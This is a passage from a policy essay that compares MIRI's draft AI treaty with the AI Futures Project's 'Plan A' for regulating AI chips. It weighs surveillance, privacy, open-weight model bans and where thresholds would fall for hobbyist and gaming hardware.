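Alexander lists the specific duties in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a reply to people who objected to the plan as a system of surveillance:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers of AI chips, such as Google, do the same, and need further permission to resell them.
- Data centers that hold AI chips also register, and must show inspectors that they are very secure against hackers.
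- Data centers that train AI publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run.

Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips would let either the US or China halt the chips' work at any time. If that technology isn't ready, governments would use cruder switches or make the data centers easy to stop in some other way. Beijing could therefore shut down an American company's data center, and Washington could do the same to a Chinese company's. Each country would have this power so that it could stop a run it considered dangerous without having to persuade the other.

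Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the Executive Council would control remote deactivation, which the draft lists as one possible tool, and the council can act only if all of its members agree. China could block a training run in America by withholding its inspector's approval, but it could not use the council to disable American chips without American consent.

### What the missing chips could do

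Finding 98.5% of the chips would still leave 150,000 of every 10 million H100s hidden, slightly more than the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. Running at half speed in one secret cluster, the hidden chips would perform almost 200 times as many FLOP in a month as MIRI would allow for a single run.

The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal would therefore guard against such a project for only a limited time, which is one reason the plan does not simply stop AI. Another reason, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that arms agreements tend not to last. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026.

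Under Plan A, the two governments would set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. Companies would train more powerful models during the early 2030s and pause in the middle of the decade, when AI reached about the level of the most brilliant humans. Researchers would then use these systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

Scher and colleagues would have trouble accepting such a remainder of unmonitored chips. They argue that the danger depends on how many there are, not just on their share of the total, because a secret project could succeed without most of the world's computing power. Their draft has the same practical problem, since governments may fail to find some clusters of more than 16 chips. They try to limit the damage with whistleblower protections, short-notice inspections and the ban on research that would make a hidden cluster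 more useful.

### Open-weight models and home hardware

Under Plan A, the US and China would also bar companies from producing new open-weight models after 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody would search private computers for old ones, so people could keep the models they had downloaded.

Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but offers two arguments for accepting it. First, developers can put safeguards on a model that runs on their own servers, but they can't enforce them once other people have the weights. Second, open-weight models might disappear anyway. Recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and if the price reached $10 billion by 2030, few companies would be likely to give their models away.

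The plan would require companies to publish the research behind their models instead of the weights. Any company with the same amount of computing power could then build a comparable model, and the AI Futures Project expects this to leave about ten strong competitors in three to six countries by 2035. This would help a company with a large data center, but a hobbyist can't train a frontier model from a published method. Alexander also worries that a government could adopt the ban on open weights without the publication rule meant to make up for it.

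The two plans compare as follows:

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A, as Alexander describes it |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Large training runs, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, AI chip production and sales, some research | AI chip production and sales, data centers with AI chips, AI training under a rising limit |
| Who registers or reports | Governments, which list the clusters and report transfers | Factories, buyers and data centers |
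| Resale of an AI chip | Notice and approval in the articles; lighter monitoring in the notes | Government permission |
| Who can shut chips down | The US and China together | The US or China alone |
| Open-weight models | Existing ones remain usable, with a limit on further training | Existing ones remain usable; no new ones after 2030 |
| AI chips an individual may keep at home | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Apparently none |
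| Ordinary PCs and phones | No limit, unless they count as AI chips and together exceed 16 H100-equivalents | No license; possible limits on production if it grows greatly |

MIRI's draft would restrict AI much more severely than Plan A, but it would let a private person keep far more hardware. In Alexander's account of Plan A, all new and existing AI chips go to secure data centers, and he mentions no exemption for small owners. A hobbyist with two H100s at home could keep them under MIRI's draft but would probably have to give them up or move them under Plan A.

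The difference makes some sense given what else each plan allows. MIRI's plan would keep training runs small and suppress research into doing more with less hardware, so 16 unmonitored chips could do little. Under Plan A, companies would build much more capable systems and publish how they did it, which would make unmonitored chips more useful to anyone who had enough of them.

Neither plan would take away an existing laptop or gaming PC. But MIRI's plan would restrict research into training AI on such machines, and Plan A would cut off the supply of new models to run on them.

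## The objection from people who own and build on their own computers

Many of the people who object most strongly to these plans own only one or two powerful machines. Some have built a fast desktop or keep used server parts in the basement, and others write software that trains AI on volunteers' computers. They fear losing the right to own hardware without registering it, the final say over what their chips do, and the ability to use AI in private.

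### Why Howard expected governments to monitor every computer

The general argument is older than Plan A. Jeremy Howard made it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licenses, for the most powerful AI models. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches programmers to build neural networks. He argued that people can use any general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, to do harm, and that a capable AI model is such a tool. To guarantee safety, he argued, a government would have to keep the model itself away from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

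Howard thought limits on training would fail too, because GPUs are "the exact same hardware used for playing computer games". He wrote that in 2023 the world used more computing capacity for games than for AI. Gamers could install a small program and lend their GPUs to a shared training run, much as volunteers lent their computers to Folding@home, which simulates proteins, and SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life. To prevent this, a government would have to make every manufacturer build monitoring into its chips, since anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model would buy from a company that didn't. Howard concluded that the white paper's rules would work only with surveillance of all computers and the bombing of data centers, which Yudkowsky had proposed a few months before.

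Howard quoted Shavit's objection to monitoring personal computers, which Shavit had used as a reason to regulate training instead. Howard answered that if personal computers can train large models together, regulating training requires the same monitoring.

That is a good argument against a government that insists on catching every training run. It is weaker against MIRI's draft and Plan A, which both accept that some chips will go unmonitored. So a lot depends on how much training gamers could do together. Howard's two precedents show that volunteers will lend their computers, but work on proteins and radio signals is much easier to split into separate jobs than training a large model. His comparison of gaming and AI capacity also predates most of the AI chips now in use.

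Howard would regulate what people do with AI. Someone who caused harm would be liable for it, and anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. If a desktop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers. He admits this would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers. This approach works if governments find the dangerous equipment before somebody misuses it, but liability alone would not do much about a pandemic.

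### Home servers and used chips

Howard's example of a home machine came from George Hotz, a programmer whose company, Tiny Corp, was designing a computer for training AI. Hotz had asked in an interview, "What's the most power you can get into your house without arousing suspicion?" One answer was the power an electric car charger uses, so he designed the machine around that. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, within the range of home car chargers. A garage could therefore hold about half the hardware that MIRI's draft would allow without monitoring.

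Most people can't afford eight H100s, but they can wait for the price to fall. One reader who replied to Alexander's essay on chip regulation had built a desktop in 2016 from old server parts, because they were much cheaper than new hardware of the same power. This reader feared that the government would restrict powerful home servers, or make their owners register them, just as old data-center hardware became cheap enough to buy, but wasn't worried about losing a laptop or a phone.

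Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year. A chip of the H100's generation now costs $25,000 on average. At that rate of decline, the same performance would cost about $4,200 in five years and $1,400 in eight. A registry with a fixed performance threshold would then cover machines that many hobbyists could afford.

The reader proposed a different threshold, under which governments could regulate hardware too powerful to run at home but would have to leave alone anything that could plausibly run from a normal 120-volt outlet. They would also have to raise the limit as technology improved. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and an ordinary American outlet supplies up to about 1,800, so a desktop with an H100 would be exempt, and any registry that lists individual H100s would break the rule.

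Under Plan A, the main problem would be the restriction on resale, not registration. A retired H100 might never reach the used market, since its owner would need permission to resell it. But the parts in the 2016 desktop were probably ordinary server processors, which none of the main proposals would register.

Few people would lose anything they own today. Another reader asked why anyone should care what a few hobbyists hate if AI might endanger humanity. If it does, their convenience matters far less than that danger, but many more people may be affected by the time today's AI chips cost as much as a gaming card.

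### Chips that refuse to train AI

Plan A would not change the chips in existing laptops and phones. But Alexander explains that if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might need to cap production, have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that people couldn't use them to train AI, or do both. The cap would come with permits that manufacturers could trade, and it would raise prices like a tax.

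Alexander thinks the redesign is more likely, and he seems to consider it the milder option because redesigned chips would need no tax or limit. People who build their own computers tend to think it is worse. The reader with the home server compared it to DRM, the digital locks companies use to control what buyers do with films or software. He already avoids Nvidia's cards because Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of them. Another reader agreed that hardware would need restrictions but would rather go back to the computers of ten or twenty years ago than use modern ones with some functions removed.

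That preference makes sense, because a slow chip can still do whatever its owner wants, only more slowly. A chip that blocks AI training is more complicated, because training, graphics and running finished models all use similar arithmetic. The manufacturer could make the chip bad at that arithmetic, which might also make it worse for games. Or it could add a mechanism that examines what the owner's program is doing and stops it if it looks like training. The owner would then have to trust the manufacturer, and whichever government wrote the rules, about what else the mechanism examines.

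A lock of this kind could also stop harmless work. Someone who trains a small model to recognize birdsong uses the same basic method as a company training a frontier model. A law can exempt small projects by setting a threshold, and a court can forgive an honest mistake, but a chip in a home computer can't easily detect whether it is running a small job or part of a huge one. Alexander doesn't explain how the redesigned chips would distinguish the two.

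The fear of losing control therefore concerns something Plan A does suggest, but only as a response to much higher production. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s if AI does not cause an economic boom.

### If new models run only in data centers

Some people would accept both a registry and altered chips if they could still run AI at home. They need open-weight models, which anyone can download, to do this. Plan A would ban new open-weight models, so people who wanted the latest AI would have to use it on a company's computers.

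*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to what governments could see under Plan A. The plan would put all or most inference, the running of finished models, in data centers where governments could tap the optical cables and read the traffic as plain text. For some consumer services, companies would promise "zero data retention", meaning they would not store what users typed. The essay gives Plan A's worldwide caps on computing capacity for each level of privacy. The last column of the table divides these caps among 8 billion people.

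| Privacy promise | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share per person |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | One chip for every 80,000 people |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | One chip for every 80 people |
| None | 100 billion | About 12 chips each |

"Probabilistic" presumably means companies would keep only some conversations. If the world reached all three caps, the full promise would apply to about a millionth of the capacity, and only relatively weak models would qualify.

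The fraction somewhat exaggerates the loss of privacy. A hundred billion H100-equivalents is the capacity of a future economy full of AI, and much of it would presumably run factories and laboratories. But the essay points out that people would also use AI to plan businesses, design products and run political campaigns. They have good reasons to keep that work confidential, and the most useful models for it would come without the full promise.

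The promise would also be hard to enforce. If the US or China broke the agreement on AI training, the other could shut down its chips. The essayist wrote that the people behind the plan "have a hope, which is not a plan," after finding no similar penalty for a government that kept data it had promised to discard.

One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be even worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they used it. The author also said that Plan A would still work without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of inference under zero data retention. This big concession means a government could track AI chips and still let people run new models at home, so someone could support the tracking and oppose the ban.

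Dropping the ban would also carry a risk. When another reader predicted that terrorists would use open-weight models to engineer pandemics, one of the authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought the defenses built under Plan A in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

Other readers doubted that Plan A would make privacy worse. One noted that the US government can already, in theory, monitor conversations with any model on a large company's servers, and that very few people run models at home. Alexander gives the example of a mass shooter who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over troubling posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to. Alexander argues that people who fear surveillance should want Plan A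 because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, but by the essay's figures that would protect only a small part of what people do with AI. His example is also a good reason to want a model at home, where no employee reads the conversation.

The essay answers the point about small numbers by comparing open-weight models to encryption. Most people don't seek out strong encryption, but if enough people do use it, the government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who later needs it can start using it. Open weights also help people who don't own powerful hardware. A medium-sized company can run a model on its own servers, and customers can choose a provider that specializes in privacy.

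Another reason Howard wanted the weights was that someone who has them can retrain the model for a new task or study what happens inside it, while a customer of a restricted service gets only the answers. He feared a society of "haves" with full access to the best models and "have-nots" who could use them only through a restricted service. He wanted to give everyone access instead, because he thought that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, and that many independent experts would find threats that a single company missed.

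Plan A would not end private use of AI, though, because the models people had already downloaded would still work. By the mid-2030s, those models would be at least five years old and far behind the ones in data centers. Home users also already depend on companies for new models. Most open-weight models come from China, and Alexander expects new ones only if a few large Chinese companies keep spending billions of dollars on products they give away, while their government grows more skeptical. Even the essay's author thinks governments will probably ban open weights without Plan A, but sees no reason to stop opposing it.

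### Whether governments would gain new powers

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that Plan A would regulate, raised a broader objection. He wrote that states have caused more of the horrors of the past than companies have, and that network taps and the power to shut down most training would give a state the tools for "deep repression and control". Plan A's inspectors would look for people who broke the deal, but Krier saw little that would stop their own governments from abusing the system.

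The AI Futures Project replied, in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), that the US government already has this power. It can find out what happens in a data center, take control of a company under the Defense Production Act (a law that lets the president direct private industry), and use export controls to block the release of a model. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see.

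This answers only part of the objection. One reader noted that an American president who used these powers would suffer politically and might lose in court. Another reader, in the discussion of the LessWrong essay, pointed out that the government can now demand recorded AI conversations when it has good reason to suspect a crime, whereas a permanent tap would give it the data without a demand that the company could contest. One of Plan A's authors later admitted that the plan would make governments more involved in AI than they are today, and that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to use the power badly.

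Krier also thought it misleading to describe Plan A as close to mandatory open source when it would ban open weights. The AI Futures Project replied that open source is useful mainly because users can check a program for hidden flaws. It argued that training code and data serve this purpose better than weights, which people mostly cannot interpret yet. Code and data are also safer to publish, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes much less computing power than training a new one.

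Readers disputed the claim about checking. One preferred weights because more of today's methods for examining models work with weights alone. In reply, an author conceded that most of the training data would be in a database that outsiders couldn't fully check without AI. But even perfect information about a model's training would not give a home user privacy. The user could read every line of the code and still not know whether a company or a government was reading the conversation.

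How much of this loss people will accept depends on what they expect from AI. Howard cited an estimate that transformative general AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments act. If the estimate Howard cited is right, Plan A would take away a lot of freedom to prevent something that was unlikely to happen by 2043 anyway.

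The blogger thezvi collected other reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam called the plan a "recipe for authoritarianism" and said it violated at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. He accepted that the plan was meant to prevent authoritarianism, but he considered a runaway AI very unlikely. thezvi, who expects superintelligence soon, found the charge exaggerated. He pointed out that free countries already impose harsher controls through tax reporting, the war on drugs and rules about who may provide health care. He also disapproves of many of those controls, so the comparison is only a modest defense of adding another.

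Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was undecided because he doesn't know how AI will develop. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he expected superintelligence in 2030. He dislikes some AI companies' campaign against open source, but thinks Plan A is friendlier to open source than earlier proposals because it would require companies to publish their research. He suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. thezvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep the agreement, because people have ignored supposed red lines for AI before.

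### Chips and controlled medicines

Alexander's main reply to the charge of a "surveillance state" is that governments already regulate other products this way, including controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also protect their stock. He writes that none of this has produced a dystopia, and that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them.

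He admits that the medicine rules are a nuisance. Doctors like him fill out extra forms and argue with pharmacists, and patients miss doses when something goes wrong or supplies run short. But the rules don't make the drugs very expensive, since a month of Xanax costs about $14. He guesses that Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent. He also guesses that the chip industry, now more heavily regulated than about half of American industries, would become more heavily regulated than about 95% of them. He adds the possible temporary tax on consumer hardware and the end of new open-weight models, and calls the combined downsides "substantial".

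The comparison works well for factories and large companies. It is less reassuring for the people at the end of the chain:

| | Controlled medicine | AI chip under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Registers and accepts inspections | Registers and accepts inspections |
| Business that holds it | Pharmacy registers and protects its stock | Data center registers and protects its chips |
| Individual | Needs a prescription; the pharmacy records the sale | Apparently can't keep one at home; uses it through a company |
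| Resale | Illegal for the patient | Requires government permission |

The Xanax rules do affect patients, although Alexander writes that they didn't affect most people who weren't Xanax factories. Patients need a prescription before they can buy the drug, and by his own description, pharmacies enter every sale to a customer in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. If governments treated AI chips exactly like Xanax, they would come very close to licensing personal hardware, because a hobbyist who wanted one H100 would need a professional to approve the purchase and would be named in a permanent record.

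Under Plan A, private individuals would not buy AI chips at all, so no one would be in the position of a patient who takes a prescription drug home. A general anesthetic is a better comparison, because hospitals keep the drug and patients receive it there while staff watch and take notes. Hardly anyone minds, because hardly anyone wants to take an anesthetic at home. But many people want a private computer that can run AI, and the records a data center could keep about them would reveal far more than a prescription does.

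Enforcement of the medicine rules can also be harsh. Alexander mentions cocaine, whose prohibition led to drug cartels, stop-and-frisk searches and no-knock police raids. The US controls cocaine and Xanax under the same law, but regulation of Xanax is mostly paperwork because most users can get it legally, while almost all demand for cocaine is illegal. AI chips are already smuggled, but the main buyers are in China, and investigators can look for the chips at borders and in large data centers. Police would have much less reason to search hobbyists' homes, unless a few chips in a home could do something dangerous.

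Alexander also denies that anyone would need a license for a laptop or a phone. If governments had to limit production, he writes, buyers would "just pay the tax". Unlike a license requirement, a tax doesn't let an official refuse a buyer who pays it. But the reader with the home server had already said they weren't worried about laptops and phones. Alexander's answer helps that reader only if the law treats a powerful home computer like a laptop rather than a small data center.

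## Whether a rule can separate AI chips from home computers

Chipmakers publish the speed, memory and connections of their products, so anyone can compare an AI chip with a home computer. The gap is wide for laptops and ordinary gaming PCs, much narrower for the best gaming cards, and absent for some new desktop machines, because they contain a data-center chip.

### Comparing chips at the same precision

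Nvidia's GPUs have general-purpose cores, which do graphics and most other work, and "tensor cores", which multiply small grids of numbers for neural networks. Nvidia rates the H100's tensor cores at 1,979 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s). That figure assumes a "sparse" network, in which half of the weights are zero in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Developers usually can't count on this during training, so the useful figure is half that, about 989 TFLOP/s. The table gives the speed without sparsity for every machine.

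| Machine | 16-bit TFLOP/s | In H100s | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other GPUs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, a current data-center GPU | 4,000 | 4.0 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3,000 GB/s | Not listed |
| DGX Station, a desktop AI workstation | 2,500 | 2.5 | 252 GB | 7.1 TB/s | About 100 GB/s | $92,887 |
| H100 | 989 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | About $25,000 |
| RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025 | 209.5 | 0.21 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s | $1,999 |
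| RTX 5080, the next card down | 112.6 | 0.11 | 16 GB | 0.96 TB/s | 128 GB/s | $999 |

Nvidia is the source for the specifications of the Rubin, the workstation and the gaming cards. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* gives the gaming cards' launch prices. TechRadar's *Nvidia GB300 DGX station desktop PC goes on sale for almost $91,100* gives the workstation's price, which is for a Supermicro model.

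The workstation is faster than an H100 because it has a newer data-center chip. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available at Last*, Nvidia appears to use salvaged B300 chips with only seven of their eight memory stacks working. These chips have about 12% less memory than the server version but are otherwise similar.

An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of an H100's speed, two-fifths of its memory and half its memory bandwidth. The gap is wider in communication between chips, because gaming cards use PCIe, the standard connection inside a PC, which is a seventh as fast as the H100's dedicated link.

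The RTX 5090, a $2,000 gaming card, outperforms the H100 on some measures. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which doesn't use the tensor cores, the RTX 5090 reaches about 105 TFLOP/s and the H100 reaches 67. A rule based on that measure would rank the gaming card above the chip the rule was meant to control.

Laptops are harder to place because they vary so much. The fastest gaming laptops have a GPU that Nvidia also calls an RTX 5090, but it uses the smaller chip from the desktop RTX 5080. *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* gives it 44 to 57 TFLOP/s on its general-purpose cores, depending on the power supply. The desktop version of the chip does 16-bit work twice as fast on its tensor cores as on its general-purpose cores. If the same is true of the laptop version, it is about a tenth as fast as an H100. Most people's laptops have no separate GPU and are even slower.

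The gap between the best gaming cards and the best data-center chips has also grown. An H100 had six times the 16-bit speed of the RTX 4090, the top gaming card of its day, and a little over three times the memory. A Rubin has 19 times the speed of an RTX 5090 and nine times the memory. Drawing a line between new gaming cards and new AI chips is therefore getting easier. But H100s will still be around after Rubins arrive, and a rule that covers them has to include chips less than five times as fast as an RTX 5090.

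### Sparing laptops but not gaming cards

The size of this gap came up in a 2025 online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book's online appendices described chips like the H100 as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than consumer CPUs. A critic objected that the comparison should be with consumer GPUs, because their owners would be the first to reach a limit, and doubted that an H100 was thousands of times better than a consumer GPU.

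A co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, who helped write the passage, largely agreed. The co-author thought the gap between an H100 and a top consumer GPU was probably less than tenfold, and the specifications confirm this for the RTX 5090 and RTX 5080. Nvidia also markets some desktop GPUs for AI. These were often within a factor of three of data-center chips, and the co-author expected the treaty to classify and control them as AI chips.

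But the co-author defended the comparison with ordinary computers because it bears on how much the treaty would burden the public. The co-author wrote that banning the best consumer GPUs wouldn't be so bad, but banning laptops would be very burdensome or impossible. The co-author thought an H100 might be 3 to 300 times better at AI than most laptops, but knew of no good published work on the question. Another participant pointed out that most of a laptop's computing power is in its GPU, so comparing H100s with CPUs couldn't show how a limit would affect laptops either.

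This exchange is one of the clearest admissions from the advocates' side that a treaty might cover some gaming hardware. It doesn't commit MIRI to anything, since the co-author described these opinions as weak and the definition of an AI chip is still undecided. In the published paper, Scher and colleagues are more protective of home users in general. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

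It would also be hard to keep a ban on the best gaming cards from covering laptops. The desktop RTX 5090 is only about twice as fast as the laptop version. A government could set its limit between the two, but gaming hardware improves, and laptops would probably cross a fixed limit within a few generations. The RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card two generations before the 5090, reached 71 TFLOP/s, less than Nvidia's second-best gaming card reaches now.

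The 16-chip cluster limit leaves far more room. It equals 48 to 160 consumer PCs by MIRI's ratio of 3 to 10 per H100. A very ambitious home machine with eight gaming cards would be 0.8 to 2.7 H100-equivalents, counting each card as one PC. Even at the higher figure, it would take six such machines to reach 16.

MIRI's estimate of 3 to 10 fits expensive gaming PCs better than typical ones. By rated speed, reaching the limit takes 76 RTX 5090s or 257 RTX 5070s, and even the 5070 is a fairly good card. The estimate therefore makes the limit look closer to what ordinary people own than it is.

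Eight RTX 5090s come to about 1.7 H100-equivalents. At their launch price they cost $16,000, less than one H100, and they have 256 GB of memory in total, more than three times as much. But they would draw about 4.6 kilowatts and could exchange data only over PCIe. For running a finished model or training a small one, the eight cards may well be the better purchase.

### Gaming cards in place of AI chips

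Somebody with enough money could apply the same reasoning to thousands of cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examined what would happen if Chinese buyers did this to get around American limits on AI chips.

The study, which predates GPT-5, combined a technical literature review, interviews with experts in distributed computing, and simulations of how many high-end gaming cards a buyer could collect by 2035. In the baseline scenario, the buyer imports cards legally and avoids provoking stricter controls. In the second, the buyer spends massively and keeps broad market access. IAPS considers this scenario implausible and treats it as an upper bound. In the third, the buyer has to rely partly on smuggling because enforcement is better.

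IAPS concluded that a well-funded buyer could assemble a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut the number to roughly a third. According to news reports that IAPS cites, some of this was already happening on a smaller scale, with Chinese workshops adding memory to gaming cards or rebuilding them to fit in servers, and resellers stockpiling them.

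Gaming cards are attractive because of their price. IAPS estimated that high-end gaming cards gave three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-center chips. At the prices in the table, an RTX 5090 costs about $9.50 per TFLOP/s and an H100 about $25, a ratio of 2.6. Electricity costs offset part of the saving, because matching one H100 takes almost five RTX 5090s, which together draw nearly four times as much power.

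IAPS thought the cards were already suitable for small and moderate AI jobs. A large stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computation as IAPS then expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It wouldn't be enough to keep up with the leading companies. The cards have less memory bandwidth, awkward drivers, and shapes that don't suit server racks, and Nvidia's software license prohibits using many of them in data centers. IAPS thought good engineers could manage most of these problems but would still train models more slowly.

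IAPS expected data-center chips to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. The Rubin is already well over five times as fast by rated 16-bit speed. Rated speed isn't the same as training speed, but gaming cards' slower memory and links should make their disadvantage in training even larger, so the study probably overstates how long they will remain a good substitute.

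IAPS mainly recommended keeping the existing legal distinction between chips "designed or marketed for use in data centers" and other chips, at least for now. A technical definition would be better in the long run, but IAPS knew of none that chip designers couldn't get around. Meanwhile, it wanted the government to monitor where gaming cards went, require sellers to check their customers, and restrict exports of any future card that proved highly suitable for large AI jobs. It also asked manufacturers to make gaming cards more clearly different from AI chips. Nvidia already had a commercial reason to do this, since it earns more when companies buy the more expensive AI chips, and it had already limited the AI performance of some gaming cards.

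Gaming cards are a substitute for AI chips when someone buys a hundred thousand of them. That is a reason to monitor bulk buyers and large data centers, but it gives little reason to record who owns a single card. However, a redesign that made bulk purchases less useful would also weaken the card in a hobbyist's PC.

### Where each rule would put the line

A government could use price, speed, memory, links to other chips, place of use or cluster size to define which chips or machines it regulates. The table shows how a plausible version of each rule would apply to seven owners.

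| Owner has | New price above $10,000 per chip | As fast as one H100 | 80 GB or more per chip | GPU link faster than PCIe | In a data center | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gaming PC with an RTX 5090 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Eight RTX 5090s in a garage | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| A DGX Spark, a small AI desktop | No | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |
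| One H100 at home | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | No |
| A DGX Station under a desk | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | No | No |
| A game studio with 150 RTX 5090s | No | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| A company with 10,000 RTX 5090s in a server hall | No | No | No | No | **Yes** | **Yes** |

The last owner has the computing power of more than 2,000 H100s, but no rule based on individual chips covers that owner. The first four rules mostly cover people who have a single good machine.

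In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tries to reassure people about their own computers by arguing that an H100 costs $40,000, so any device that cost less doesn't contain that type of chip. This is true of a new laptop or phone, even at the lower average H100 price of $25,000. It isn't true of second-hand chips, because someone could buy a used H100 for $4,000. A rule based on the current price would stop covering the chip as it got cheaper. That would please hobbyists, but it would also let anyone build a large cluster from old chips. A rule based on the launch price would keep covering the chip, so a hobbyist would have to register one that cost no more than a good gaming PC.

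The argument also depends on what "that type of chip" means. Nvidia sells the DGX Spark, a desktop computer about the size of a thick paperback, specifically for AI. CyberPowerPC's *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ Desktop AI Supercomputer* listed it at $4,679 in June 2026. The Spark is much slower than an H100, but its chip quite possibly counts as an AI chip under the definition in MIRI's draft, which is a chip designed primarily for AI.

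Alexander adds that combining hundreds of smaller chips to equal one H100 would be very inefficient. It may take hundreds of phone chips, but five RTX 5090s match an H100's rated speed. Slow connections between them would reduce that speed somewhat, though much less than with phones.

A speed limit can separate an H100 from any current gaming card if it specifies the right kind of arithmetic. *Article II* of the annotated treaty on the book's website multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This works for the H100, which gets the same score in both formats, but a Rubin scores as about four H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and almost nine in 8-bit. An RTX 5090 scores as 0.21 H100s in the mode that training normally uses, which adds up results in 32 bits, and 0.42 in a faster, less precise mode. Reaching the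 treaty's limit therefore takes 76 of the cards in the first mode or 38 in the second.

The exemption proposed in one reply to Alexander, for anything that can run from a normal American outlet, would in effect limit electrical power instead of speed. It would exempt the DGX Station, which draws 1,600 watts, but not the eight gaming cards in a garage, which are slower even combined. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so the exemption would cover faster machines over time without anyone raising the limit. Home users would like that, but it makes wattage a poor measure of what a machine can do.

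Designers would also build chips to fit just under any limit. Another reader of Alexander's essay thought an arbitrary limit was fine, since food inspectors reject apple butter with an average of four rodent hairs per 100 grams and accept it with three. Someone replied that nobody pays extra for more rodent hair. Because buyers do pay for more computing power, the chip just under the limit would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would feel pressure to lower the limit. IAPS's warning about technical definitions supports this concern. The best protection for home users is a wide gap between the limit and the computers they own, so that regulators can lower the limit a little without covering those computers.

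**Memory.** An 80 GB memory threshold covers the wrong people more often than the other rules do, because running a large model at home takes a lot of memory but not much speed. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB, more than an H100. If Nvidia counted sparsity in the DGX Spark's advertised speed, as it did for the DGX Station, that speed is about the same as an RTX 5070's and a sixteenth of an H100's. An Apple Mac Studio with 256 GB, which costs $12,299 according to TechRadar, would also exceed the threshold, and many of its buyers edit video or make music.

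MIRI's cluster limit has the same problem. Scher and colleagues would also count a cluster as too large if its chips had more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in sixteen H100s. If memory that a GPU shares with the CPU counts, eleven DGX Sparks would exceed that limit, though together they cost about $51,000 and have less computing power than a single H100. Two linked DGX Stations would also exceed it, because each has 748 GB.

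A rule based on fast links between GPUs would exempt nearly all home users, since gaming cards have only PCIe. But it would cover scientists who need those links for work other than AI. Nvidia advertises the H100 for comparing DNA sequences and for physics calculations as well as AI. The rule would also miss a company with 10,000 gaming cards, which IAPS expects could train large models at reduced speed. Network speed between machines would be a worse test, because the $4,679 DGX Spark has a 200-gigabit port, eight times the treaty's limit for links between machines.

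A rule based on place of use, covering only chips in data centers, would exempt all seven owners except the company with the server hall. Nobody would have to judge whether a chip was for games or for AI. But the rule could mistakenly cover, for example, a hobbyist who rents a shelf in a commercial data center for a home-built server, or a company that streams video games from racks of gaming cards. Someone could also avoid the rule by putting the machines in a warehouse and not calling it a data center.

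Nvidia's license also goes by where a chip is used, but it is only a contract, and Nvidia can't enforce it until it learns of a violation. The legal phrase that IAPS wants to keep refers to a chip's intended use rather than its actual location. Under that test, a DGX Station would probably be covered because Nvidia designed its chip for servers, even though the machine sits under a desk. The DGX Spark probably wouldn't be, since Nvidia designed and sells it for use on desks.

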